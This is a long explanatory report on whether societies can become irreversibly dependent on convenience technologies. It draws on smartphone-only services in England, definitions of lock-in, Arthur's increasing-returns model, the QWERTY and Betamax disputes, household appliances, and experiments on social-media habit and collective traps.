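# Can dependence on convenience technologies become irreversible?

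## What would it mean for comfort to lock a society in?

People adopt many technologies to save time and effort or to avoid discomfort. Skills, buildings, laws and expectations then adjust, until doing without the technology is harder than it was before anyone had it. Philosophers noticed this long ago. *Three Species of Technological Dependency* (Gerrie, 2008) traces a notion of dependency through the work of Marshall McLuhan, Herbert Marcuse and Jacques Ellul, who all thought technology strongly influenced people's lives without fully determining them. Economists and historians have studied the related question of why societies stay with technologies they might do better without. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have begun to ask whether a whole civilisation could come to rely on machines irreversibly.

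### A town that needs a smartphone

In a hypothetical English town, a resident needs a smartphone to pay, to park and to book a doctor. *Digital Done Right* (2026), a study of older people in England by the charity Age UK, describes all three as increasingly online by default. It also reports that offline alternatives are shrinking and that some offices advertise them only online. No UK law obliges a business to take cash, as Parliament's Treasury Committee noted in *Acceptance of cash*. Many of the committee's witnesses complained of car parks that had stopped taking it, according to STV News in *Firms 'may need to be forced to accept cash'*.

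Doctors' surgeries are the least clear case. *GP online bookings causing isolation for older people, finds study*, published by Digital Health, reports a survey in which one in three of 668 respondents over 75 could book an appointment only online. The survey came from Re-engage, a charity for lonely older people, so its respondents probably find such systems harder than most. Re-engage's *Care on Hold* (2026) describes how Bill, who is 81, walked into his surgery in October 2025 and learned that he could not book face to face. He and his daughter then spent nearly an hour setting up an account and filling in forms. The health board for his area says that every practice must accept patients who phone or walk in, so the older route still existed as a rule even though Bill could not use it.

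A convenience technology is one that people adopt mainly because it saves them time, effort or discomfort. *The Cost Of Convenience*, published by The Dish in 2014, quotes the legal scholar Tim Wu using the phrase for instant mashed potatoes and automatic transmissions. Phone payment and online booking also fit the definition, at least at first. In *What happens when the digital option is the only one available?*, published in The Business Times, the chief technology officer of Singapore's government technology agency recalled that people could once queue at a counter or finish the same task online in about five minutes, and most sensibly went online. Convenience to the user explains that choice much better than it explains why the counters later closed, since an organisation that closes a counter saves money partly by having its customers do more of the work and supply the equipment.

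A person or a society depends on a technology, rather than merely using it, when losing it would leave them worse off than if nobody had ever adopted it. A cook who lost instant mashed potato would boil potatoes, as before. But if the invented town lost its phones, it would not return to how it was in 1995, because the parking meters have gone and the bank has sold its branch. According to a count by the consumer group Which?, cited by Age UK, 69 per cent of the bank and building society branches open in January 2015 have since closed.

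Under this definition, a person can depend on a technology without using it themselves. Cynthia, a 90-year-old whom Age UK interviewed, has never done anything online, and her nephew does her banking over the internet. About 1.4 million people over 65 in England never go online, and some of them are in her position.

Dependence differs from addiction, in which a person keeps using something they would like to stop using, or suffers when they stop. A person can be dependent without any craving. The Singaporean official points out that a confident phone user can lose access to a bank account because a thief takes the phone or a login code goes to an old number. A person can also be addicted without being dependent, like someone who cannot leave a phone game alone but would lose nothing they need if it vanished. The person with the stolen phone needs a fallback, meaning an older method that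 somebody has kept working in case the convenient one fails or people give it up.

### How the town got there, and whether it will stay

An outcome is path dependent if it could easily have been different had earlier events gone differently. For example, the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before its Civil War, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) attributes the later adoption of a single gauge largely to the Union's victory. An outcome is locked in if, once it has arisen, it is likely to persist, because leaving it would require sacrifices or be impossible, or because nobody who could end it wants to.

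Path dependence and lock-in can occur separately. If a council chooses its parking contractor almost at random and replaces it three years later, the choice was path dependent but locked nothing in. Piped water shows lock-in without path dependence, because nearly any society that could afford it would have adopted it, whatever the order of events, and no city is likely to go back to wells.

Age UK writes that "There is no holding back the tide", because the economic incentives are so strong. If that is right, the smartphone town's move online was close to inevitable, but the survival of the fallback looks much more open. The BBC's *Shops could be forced to accept cash in future, MPs warn* reports that Australia and parts of the EU are planning rules that would make sellers of essentials take cash in some circumstances, while a British minister told the MPs' inquiry that the government had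 no such plans. Countries with identical phones may therefore differ in how badly a resident fares when the phone fails.

It also matters whether customers are locked in to one supplier or a society is locked in to a technology. Businesses usually use the term for customers who cannot easily leave a supplier. Britain's National Parking Platform addresses that problem by letting drivers pay with any approved app at more than 1,200 locations, but they still need a smartphone. *Why government-backed parking apps could alienate older drivers*, published by Motoring Research, cites a breakdown firm's estimate that up to 2.9 million older drivers could be unable to use such apps. This is a rough upper limit, which the firm calculated by combining licence records with the share of older people who go online by phone. Even so, freeing customers from a single supplier can leave a society just as dependent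 on the technology.

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich called the wider condition radical monopoly, in which one type of product dominates how a need is met, regardless of brand. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) extends the idea to digital tools and calls them the only way to interact with the rest of society, at least in Western societies. This overstates the situation in England, where people like Cynthia get by with help, but it fairly describes where the invented town is heading.

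### Unable to leave, or able and unwilling

The philosopher Toby Ord came close to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can get out of. In *The Precipice* (2020), lock-in happens once key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) decided against that wording in *AGI and Lock-in*. Applying it requires deciding which people or machines count and what options each of them has, which is difficult if someone has built some of the machines to dislike certain changes.

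Their own definition runs on uncertainty. A feature of humanity's long-term future is locked in at some time if two conditions hold:

- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define the uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imagined observer, not the people living through the change. This observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours and treats only effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather, as random. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that in 2030 the observer sees a one in two chance that people in the far future will still be able to run a hospital without computers, and that by 2060 the chance has fallen to one in a thousand. Then something locked in between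 those dates, whether or not anyone alive noticed. If the chance had been one in a thousand all along, nothing locked in during those years, however completely the hospitals relied on their computers.

MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, adopts this definition as the best he knows and gives a further reason for not requiring inability. Powerful people might shape a society in a certain way and keep doing so indefinitely, perhaps with the help of AI-run institutions. They could change their minds and alter the society, but they never do. A definition that required everyone to be unable to change the society would exclude this case, which MacAskill regards as a central example of lock-in. He concedes that "notable" and "significantly" are vague, so the definition draws no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path dependence that happens to be strong and predictable.

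MacAskill was writing about rulers, but the point seems to apply at least as well to comfort, where nobody is forced to stay. The council in the invented town could bring back coin-operated meters next year, and residents could ask it to, but most don't because the app works and the meters were a nuisance. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* calls this a "social ratchet effect", in which habit and comfort inhibit any individual will to go back. If lock-in is defined by probability rather than inability, a society of contented users is locked in when the chance of anyone leaving has dropped to almost nothing, even though they are still able to leave.

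Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix a society's course from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind. This is a serious gap when applied to comfort. The definition treats people who have tried both stoves and central heating, and prefer central heating, the same as people who no longer know there was ever a choice. Calling a dependence irreversible can therefore mean three different things, which are worth keeping separate. "Hard to reverse" describes how much money and effort reversal would take. "Nobody wants to reverse it" describes preferences, which can change in an afternoon if the system fails. "Cannot be reversed" describes what people are still able to do, and it needs much more evidence than the other two.

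### Four degrees of reversibility

The scale below is original to this report and sorts cases by who would have to act, and for how long, to reverse the dependence.

1. One person can go back. Andrew, who is 82 and lives in Hertfordshire, told Age UK that if a car park required him to download an app he would look elsewhere. He can do this for as long as there is an elsewhere, which is not up to him.

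2. Only coordinated action can. Singapore's transport authority planned to retire an older fare card for adults in favour of a system called SimplyGo, which 64 per cent of adult commuters were using by December 2023. The old card showed the fare and the remaining balance at the gate, and SimplyGo could not do so without slowing people down. No commuter could have kept the old equipment running alone. After a public reaction the government reversed its decision and committed an estimated S$40 million to keep the older system going until at least 2030.

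3. Only rebuilding over generations can. Cars made it practical to live in dispersed suburbs, and living in suburbs makes people more dependent on cars, as *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes. A government could ban cars in a week, but the houses would still be miles from the shops.

4. Nobody able to go back will, or nobody is able. A water company could shut off a city's taps and direct everyone to wells, and it never will. The other half of this step is a society in which the last people who understood an older method have died without leaving a usable record, and nobody can work it out again.

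Piped water is on the last step, so a high place on the scale does not mean that something has gone wrong. Cases can also move along the scale. The Singaporean official observes that each successful digital service makes the next one easier to move online, while the remaining counters start to look expensive and unnecessary. This causes a drift from the first step to the second without anyone having to decide on it. Increasing returns, the economists' term for a technology becoming more attractive to each newcomer as others adopt it, have the same effect. The switching cost, meaning what a person or society must give up to move from one technology or practice to another, rises over the first three steps. On the fourth step, that cost may not be the obstacle, because it could be low and people might still never leave.

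### Years, generations, and much longer

SimplyGo's reprieve is measured in years, as is the end of Britain's copper telephone lines, which began with a trial in 2018 and is due to finish in January 2027. For customers who have not switched, engineers devised a workaround that requires no action from them and will last five years. Fallbacks quite often have an expiry date like this. The timescale for suburbs is generations, because houses and roads outlast the people who planned them.

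Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" for much longer periods. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define global value lock-in as a narrowing of the values that powerful actors might hold, and they are mostly interested in cases that last at least millions of years. MacAskill looks for effects that last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. By either standard, a dependence that took eighty years to undo would hardly count, although it could last a person's whole life. Written records go back only a few thousand years, so they provide a fair amount of evidence about shorter timescales but bear on these longer ones only by extrapolation.

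A short period of lock-in might still grow into a long one. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure power for only ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it means that the point of no return could come well before anyone can hold a society in place permanently. His leaders are trying to stay in power, however, while people who use a parking app only want to park, so a dependence built on comfort would have to renew itself without anyone working to extend it.

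## Why do societies stay with a technology when a better one exists?

Increasing returns can keep a technology in place without anyone's effort, and they have puzzled economists for more than a century. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* describes how Alfred Marshall encountered the puzzle in 1890. If competing firms each gain from growing, one of them should end up with the market, but Marshall could say only that it would be "whatever firm first gets a good start".

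In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur studied competing technologies by following a market one adopter at a time. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Each driver does better on the side that most others use. The proportions fluctuate at first, perhaps because a dog runs into the road, until one side gets far enough ahead that everyone adopts it. Nobody could have predicted the winning side from the drivers' preferences, and it need not be the better one.

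### Arthur's model, with numbers

Most economists cite the model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). In it, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. People enter the market one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must immediately choose a technology and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. A technology's value to a newcomer is her natural valuation of it plus a bonus, r, for each person who has already adopted it.

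Suppose an A-lover values A at 10 and B at 8, and r is 0.1. If nA people have already chosen A and nB have chosen B, then:

- A is worth 10 + 0.1 × nA to her;
- B is worth 8 + 0.1 × nB to her.

She chooses B when the second sum is larger, which happens once nB − nA is more than 20. In general, she chooses the technology she likes less when its lead exceeds her natural preference (here 2) divided by r. If B-lovers prefer B just as strongly and have the same r, they choose A once it leads by more than 20.

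While neither technology leads by more than 20 adopters, everyone follows her own taste, so the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a running score of coin tosses. Sooner or later such a score moves outside any fixed limits, and one technology, say B, gets 21 ahead. From then on even people who prefer A choose B, and each new adopter makes B more attractive still. The people who already own A keep it, but B's share of all adopters approaches 100 per cent. With these numbers, it takes 441 adopters on average (21 squared) for one technology to get 21 ahead.

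Lock-in depends on increasing returns, which make a technology more attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, one of Arthur's examples, has diminishing returns because developers use the best dam sites first, so it becomes more expensive as it spreads. When two competing technologies both have diminishing returns, whichever gets ahead becomes less attractive, new adopters tend to choose the other, and the two share the market regardless of the order in which adopters arrive. Early accidents therefore average out, but they can determine which technology dominates when returns are increasing.

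Neither technology is worse in the symmetrical example. But if A-lovers value A at 12 instead of 10, while B-lovers still value B at 10 and A at 8, then A serves the population better. The average natural valuation is 10 if everyone ends up with A and 9 if everyone ends up with B. A-lovers now hold out until B leads by more than 40, but B can still win. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* calculates the odds in such contests with the formula for "gambler's ruin", a standard result about how long a player's money lasts. Here the formula gives B a 21 in 62 chance of winning, or about one in three.

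Even without bad luck, a society can get stuck with the worse technology if the technologies improve at different rates. When all adopters have the same tastes, the first chooses whichever technology is better at the time. Her choice improves it, which gives the second adopter even more reason to choose it. A technology that starts out worse is therefore never adopted, even if it would have been far better after a thousand adopters.

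Arthur also found that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not change the result. In the first example, once B leads by 100, an A-lover gets 8 more from B than from A, so a subsidy on A must exceed 8 to make her choose it. Once B leads by 1,000, the subsidy must exceed 98. Subsidizing A can therefore be cheap early on but unworkable later, even though people are still as free to choose as before.

The model is this clear because it makes simplifying assumptions. Adopters cannot wait and do not consider who will adopt after them, and nobody owns either technology or can cut its price. Arthur's later article reports that letting people anticipate each other's choices can make lock-in worse, since a technology may win just because people expect it to. The assumption that nobody owns the technologies turned out to matter more than the assumption that adopters don't look ahead.

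### Where the bonus comes from

Networks are the simplest source of increasing returns. According to the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the lines it connects with use the same gauge. Learning is another source. Supersonic aircraft improved quickly once engineers had experience with designs that had flown, and later buyers benefited from what earlier buyers had learned.

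Complementary equipment and skills have a similar effect. A typewriter is worth more to an office if the typists for hire already know its keyboard, and a typist gains more from learning a keyboard that most offices own. Rules also fit this pattern, as they are useful largely because people expect others to follow them. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, traces such expectations to shared historical experience, which lets people coordinate without anyone directing them.

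Gregory Unruh's *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000) combines these sources to explain why industrial economies stay with fossil fuels. Firms build equipment that burns the fuel, governments provide infrastructure and write rules to suit it, and professions and interest groups form around both. Unruh calls the result a techno-institutional complex. Each part reinforces the others, so a cleaner technology can have clear economic advantages and still fail to spread. A large enough subsidy would get the next adopter to switch in Arthur's model, but in Unruh's account, a driver who receives a subsidy for a different vehicle may still face roads, repair shops and planning laws that suit the old one.

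### The dispute over the keyboard

The most famous alleged case of a worse technology winning is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The machine's metal letter bars tended to jam when a typist struck them in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce jamming. Mechanics at the arms maker Remington finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not much more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and inventors had already designed typewriters with no bars to jam. A rival layout, the Ideal, had a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words.

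In David's account, touch typing made QWERTY the standard. Touch typing appeared late in the 1880s, and typists learned it on Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. Offices then wanted machines that typists already knew how to use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, but trained typists could not easily relearn the keyboard, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

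David argued that this was the wrong outcome by pointing to a keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He cited US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which retraining a group of typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. He also quoted Apple's advertising claim that typists could work 20 to 40 per cent faster on it.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) challenged this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys*. They reviewed records of typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found almost nothing to support the view that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Three ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak typists ahead by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent. Even if real, a gain of that size may not justify the effort of relearning, and it is far smaller than Apple promised.

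David's account of how QWERTY arose has held up better than his judgment of the keyboard itself. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, tested stories about the keyboard's origins with probability theory and electronic search experiments, and found strong support for the claim that specific historical circumstances shaped it. That makes QWERTY path dependent, but not necessarily bad. The Apple IIc computer had a switch that converted its keyboard to Dvorak, though David doubted that many people would use it. A typist with her own machine can therefore abandon QWERTY without waiting for anyone else, which puts it on the lowest step of the reversibility scale and makes it a rather poor model for dependence that traps people.

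Experiments have not supported the case for harmful lock-in either. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes work from 2009 in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up laboratory markets and never found participants staying with an inferior product. But laboratory participants have not spent years training on a product or built cities around it, so the result probably bears more on simple network effects than on the kind of lock-in Unruh described.

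### Can someone profit by fixing the mistake?

Few people would deny that the past influences the future. *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996) argues that the theory of path dependence becomes dramatic only when it adds that the past locks people into choices that no longer suit them. To separate these two claims, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), and illustrated them with the contest between two home video formats, VHS and Sony's Betamax.

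If VHS and Betamax had been equally good and VHS had won by chance, the choice would have lasted but nobody would have lost by it. Liebowitz and Margolis call this first-degree path dependence. It is second-degree if Betamax would have proved better in ways that nobody could have known when people were buying. The result is then regrettable and costly to change, but it was not an avoidable error. Path dependence is third-degree if people failed to adopt a better arrangement that is or was feasible and that someone was in a position to know about. This could happen if most buyers preferred Betamax but each was unaware that the others did too.

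They call only the third degree remediable, and a case meets their demanding test only if the gain from switching exceeds all the costs, including the cost of getting everyone to agree. If getting that agreement is too expensive, then by this standard there was no feasible alternative and nothing has gone wrong.

Their main argument is that third-degree cases should be rare because someone can profit from a known remedy. In a numerical example they take from Arthur's 1989 article, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster and becomes the better choice once more than thirty people adopt. People who look only at today's payoff will always choose A. But if someone owns B, they can pay the first adopters to take it and recover the money from later ones, much as a landlord might offer low rents to the first shops in a new district. A's owner can also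 pay adopters, but cannot afford to spend as much because A creates less value in the long run.

The history of video recorders fits this argument quite well. Sony put Betamax on sale in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling VHS machines that could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by more than two to one by the middle of 1979. Betamax was not clearly the better product either. *Consumer Reports* judged the VHS picture superior in two reviews and the Betamax picture superior in one, and found no difference in a fourth. Betamax's early lead was not enough to save it, at least in a young market where both formats were owned by companies with money to spend.

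David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that the profit argument is circular because it amounts to saying that markets cannot fail, since markets would correct any failure. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not yet found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David answered that this confuses what is profitable for one firm, given the past it inherited, with which past would have been best for everyone. The charge of circularity seems only partly fair, because Liebowitz and Margolis do name a mechanism, ownership, and a historian can check whether anyone was in a position to use it.

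David is more persuasive on the cost of repairs. Many computer programs stored dates in a format that could fail in the year 2000, and he estimated that fixing them cost about $300 billion worldwide. Each repair was sensible by the time a firm made it, since starting again would usually have cost more. The large mistake becomes visible only when this spending is compared with what firms would have spent if programmers had chosen differently at the start. Society paid for that mistake, even if Liebowitz and Margolis might call it second-degree path dependence, given what the programmers knew at the time.

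A year later, David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, objected to the definition. If everyone would gain from leaving, even after paying every cost of doing so, it is hard to see why rational people would have stayed long enough for anyone to notice, so the definition excludes almost every case in advance. David uses "lock-in" for any stable state, whether good, bad or indifferent, that a system will not leave unless something outside it changes. Lock-in of this sort can last for decades and still end. He gives the example of American telecommunications, where microwave transmission undermined the industry's regulatory regime from the 1950s onwards and the break-up of the telephone company AT&T eventually followed.

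### When nobody can collect the profit

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether anyone owns the technology. Arthur's model covers technologies open to everyone, and he explicitly excluded patented techniques and trade secrets. The remedy Liebowitz and Margolis propose works only if someone owns the better technology, or something scarce that goes with it, and can charge for the improvement.

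Typing shows how a switch to a better technology can stall when whoever pays for it can't capture the gain. An employer who retrains typists loses the investment when they leave for another office. David finds it significant that the wartime Navy, rather than an ordinary business, ran the retraining experiment. Even if a new keyboard had been worth the trouble for the country as a whole, the benefit would have been spread across thousands of employers, and none of them could have charged the others for retraining typists.

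The profit argument is also weaker when the harm falls on people who are not yet born. They cannot pay anyone to prevent it, and David observes that coordinating with them is a different problem from coordinating living people. Owners have some reason to consider later generations, because a lasting asset sells for more if future buyers will want it. But Liebowitz and Margolis measure efficiency by discounted present value, which gives distant losses less weight than immediate ones. At an illustrative discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a loss of £100 a century from now counts as about 76 pence today. By that measure, a convenience that saved living people an hour a week but deprived their great-grandchildren of a useful skill could easily count as efficient.

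Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), who are sceptical of lock-in, found no empirical support for the claim that private markets get locked in to inferior technologies, but added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Those contexts include laws, school curricula and public services. Their 1995 article also cites the economist Oliver Williamson's point that politicians may deliberately make a bargain hard to change so that the parties stay bound by it.

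David recommends keeping options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like, until people know more about where a choice leads. He does not conclude that governments should pick the winning technology. For a convenience technology, keeping options open would often mean paying to maintain a fallback, which private firms have little reason to do on their own. A company can spend money to win drivers over to a better parking app and earn it back from their later business. But nobody owns the practice of managing without an app, so nobody who subsidised the first people to return to it could recover the money by charging those who followed.

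## How does a convenience turn into a necessity?

At least five mechanisms can turn a convenience into a necessity: habit, rising standards, removal of the alternative, the collective trap and loss of practice. They can help to explain why a family that managed without a washing machine in 1920 had grandchildren who could not. Increasing returns explain less of that change, though they help to explain why one technology beats another and stays ahead. Several of the five mechanisms usually operate at once, but the evidence for each is different, and so is the number of people who would have to act to undo its effects.

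### Habit

A product is habit-forming if using it today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) looked for this effect in about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in the spring of 2020. Each participant installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then offered a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They also gave a random group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. In most cases, users could not override these limits immediately.

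The payment tested for habit. If people open these apps only for the enjoyment of the moment, their use should return to normal as soon as the payments stop. Paid participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent, while they were being paid. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the following three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

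The limits were a test for self-control problems, meaning that people use more than they would have chosen in advance. Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits until the final weeks. Access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, and participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

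To estimate the long-run effect, Allcott and colleagues built a model in which using the apps builds up a stock of habit. Part of that stock carries over to the next period and makes the apps more attractive, so giving in to temptation now also increases use later. With this feedback included in the model, self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31 per cent, more than double what the limits alone removed. The estimate depends on assumptions such as habit fading at a constant rate, and the data come from volunteers in the first months of a pandemic. Self-control problems caused less than ten minutes of daily use for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent, according to a 2026 policy brief by the same three economists, also called *Digital addiction*.

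Habit alone produces only the lowest degree on the reversibility scale, where one person can go back. Like addiction, habit can exist without dependence. In this experiment, the effects of past use were already fading within weeks.

### Rising standards

A washing machine saves time only if people keep washing the same amount. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that American households washed more. Ramey's *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (2008) quotes her claim that a housewife in 1950 achieved alone a standard of health and cleanliness that had taken a staff of three or four in 1850.

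American Heritage's *Less Work For Mother?* traces the same history in laundry. Men gave up removable collars and cuffs, so somebody had to wash and iron the whole shirt. Housewives began changing both sheets every week instead of moving the top one to the bottom, and teenagers began changing their underwear daily instead of every weekend. By the 1980s, the average American housewife was washing roughly ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. The work had become far less exhausting, but it took 6.2 hours a week in 1964, up from 5.8 in 1925.

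In *Time Spent in Housework*, published by Scientific American in 1974, the sociologist Joann Vanek found that women without paid jobs spent just as much time on housework in 1966 as such women had in 1924, about 55 hours a week compared with 52.

Later researchers have disputed this. Ramey adjusted the early time diaries for women's age, education and number of children, because the women who kept them did not represent the whole country. She found that housewives' hours fell by about six a week between 1900 and 1965, and that changes in education and in the number and age of children could account for the entire fall. That leaves little of the fall to attribute to appliances, although electricity, running water and household machines did most of their spreading in those years. She also traced a rival estimate, a fall of about 42 hours, partly to a table that counted the work of servants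 and relatives as the housewife's own.

Vanek's claim is weaker over a longer period. Women of prime working age, with or without jobs, cut their housework by another 12 hours a week between 1965 and 2005. Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, recovered many of the original diaries rural women kept between 1924 and 1932, and concluded that the evidence refutes her claim. A narrower version of Cowan's argument is easier to defend, which is that in the decades when the machines arrived, households seem to have taken much of the benefit as cleaner clothes and larger homes instead of free time.

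The sociologist Elizabeth Shove, in *Comfort, Cleanliness and Convenience* (2003), explains why such gains are hard to give back. She argues that people's shared sense of what is normal, such as a daily shower or a freshly washed shirt, changes with the equipment available. Time-saving devices also let people fit more into a day, and a fuller day gives them a reason to buy more of these devices. Shove argues from history and interpretation and doesn't measure how strong the effect is.

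One person can abandon a standard that nobody else sees, such as how often to change the sheets. A visible standard is harder to abandon alone. An office worker who wears the same shirt all week damages their reputation until colleagues do the same. Rising standards can therefore move a dependence to the second degree, where only coordinated action can reverse it. They can also move it to the fourth, because nobody wants to go back. American Heritage observes that no one who has tried to wash a sheet by hand without hot running water would want to return to the scrubbing board.

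### Removal of the alternative

A household that wanted to go back might find that the old way no longer existed. In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich argued that an industrial product could gain a "radical monopoly", shutting out both rival products and people's native ability to move about, learn, build their houses and care for the sick. Building rules that no self-built house can meet are an example. The book is a polemic with scattered examples, so historians of particular trades provide better evidence.

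By the 1920s, almost every urban neighbourhood in the United States had a commercial steam laundry, and even some very poor households paid a laundress. Both lost their customers to the electric washing machine. American Heritage describes how families compared the one-time price of a machine with recurring laundry bills, and counted the housewife's labour as free. Many women ended up doing washing that somebody else had done for them.

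Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laundry must cover $200 a week for its building and boiler. With 200 customers, that is $1 each. If 120 of them buy washing machines, the remaining 80 must pay $2.50 each, so more of them leave, and by the time 20 are left the charge is $10 each. Those 20 households may have been happy with the laundry at the old price, but it closes anyway. This is increasing returns in reverse, because the old method gets worse for those who stay as others leave.

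Home deliveries declined in a similar way. Once enough housewives could drive, grocers, butchers and bakers could stop delivering and let customers carry their purchases home. American Heritage quotes a time-use expert who estimated in 1974 that women spent about one working day a week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. The NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century* reports the same shift, with homemakers spending less time on food and clothing and more on shopping, travel and household management.

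Removal usually produces the second degree of reversibility. A single customer cannot reopen a laundry, but a council could subsidise one, or a business could open one if enough people would pay. Supermarkets now deliver groceries again because enough people will pay for it. Where people have rebuilt streets and houses around the new method, removal produces the third degree, because going back would mean rebuilding them again.

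### The collective trap

Economists normally assume that people who keep using a product are better off because it exists. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. A person is in a collective trap if she prefers to use a product when others use it, but would be better off if nobody did. This can happen only if other people's use makes life worse for those who stay out, for example because they miss invitations and news.

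Students first stated how much money they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. A series of yes-or-no offers narrowed the amount to within $20. They had a reason to answer honestly, since a student who asked for too much could miss an offer she would have been glad to accept. They then answered again, assuming that all participating students at their university would also be asked to deactivate their accounts for money.

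Finally, each student chose on behalf of everyone. If the researchers picked her to decide, would she deactivate the accounts of all participating students, including her own, or leave things as they were? A student who chose to deactivate them then had to say whether she would still do so if she could have, say, $60 for leaving things alone. The money she turned down counts as what she would pay. The average answers from users were as follows:

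| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To quit alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| To quit when the others are also asked to | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| For everyone to quit | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

Added together, the TikTok averages ($55 and $24) imply that being the only student without the app is about $79 worse than nobody having it. Students who did not use TikTok would pay more than users to have it gone, an average of $65. In *Product market traps in social media*, a 2026 policy brief on the experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues report that among users who wished their app away, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

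The Instagram result is weaker than the average suggests. The median user put a small positive value on its existence, so the negative average comes from a minority who dislike it strongly. The samples were also self-selected, since only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study. The mass deactivation never took place, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at 45 per cent on average, so many probably took the question seriously. But they were still valuing something nobody had experienced.

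The result is also hard to apply to convenience technologies because students use TikTok and Instagram largely for company and entertainment. Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on navigation apps, which are much closer to a convenience technology, and found no trap. Students placed a large positive value on the apps' existence, and only 5 per cent wanted to live in a world without them. The experiment therefore shows that collective traps exist, but not that convenience technologies commonly create them. Those that make life harder for people without them are more likely to do so, such as smartphones in a town where car parks no longer take coins.

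A collective trap has the second degree of reversibility, since no student can escape it by quitting alone. Even an agreement to quit together might fail. Students still wanted $39 or $37 to quit when others were also being asked to, so some might break the agreement once their friends had left. Some parents have instead tried a pledge that depends on others joining. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign, asks families not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, and the pledge takes effect only when ten families in the same grade and school have signed.

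Companies have some reason to deepen such traps, because they can increase demand either by improving a product or by making it more unpleasant to go without it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the examples of TikTok, which hides comments from people without accounts, and X, which hides full threads. Some of these researchers founded a company that encourages groups of people to take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in that remedy.

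### Loss of practice

People who stop doing a task usually get worse at it, and children who never see anyone do it may not learn it. A person can often relearn a skill while teachers and tools remain, but once these are gone, relearning it may take generations or be impossible.

### Does anyone have to be mistaken?

Some writers trace dependence to the value people place on convenience. In *The Value of Convenience* (1993), the social theorist Thomas Tierney argued that people in modern societies treat the body's needs, and the time it takes to meet them, as obstacles for technology to overcome. In his essay *The Tyranny of Convenience* (2018), Tim Wu writes that he prefers to brew his coffee but mostly drinks instant because it is so easy, and he suspects that convenience often overrides what people think they prefer. He also argues that convenience makes alternatives hard to consider.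 Once someone has used a washing machine, for example, washing by hand seems irrational even when it would be cheaper.

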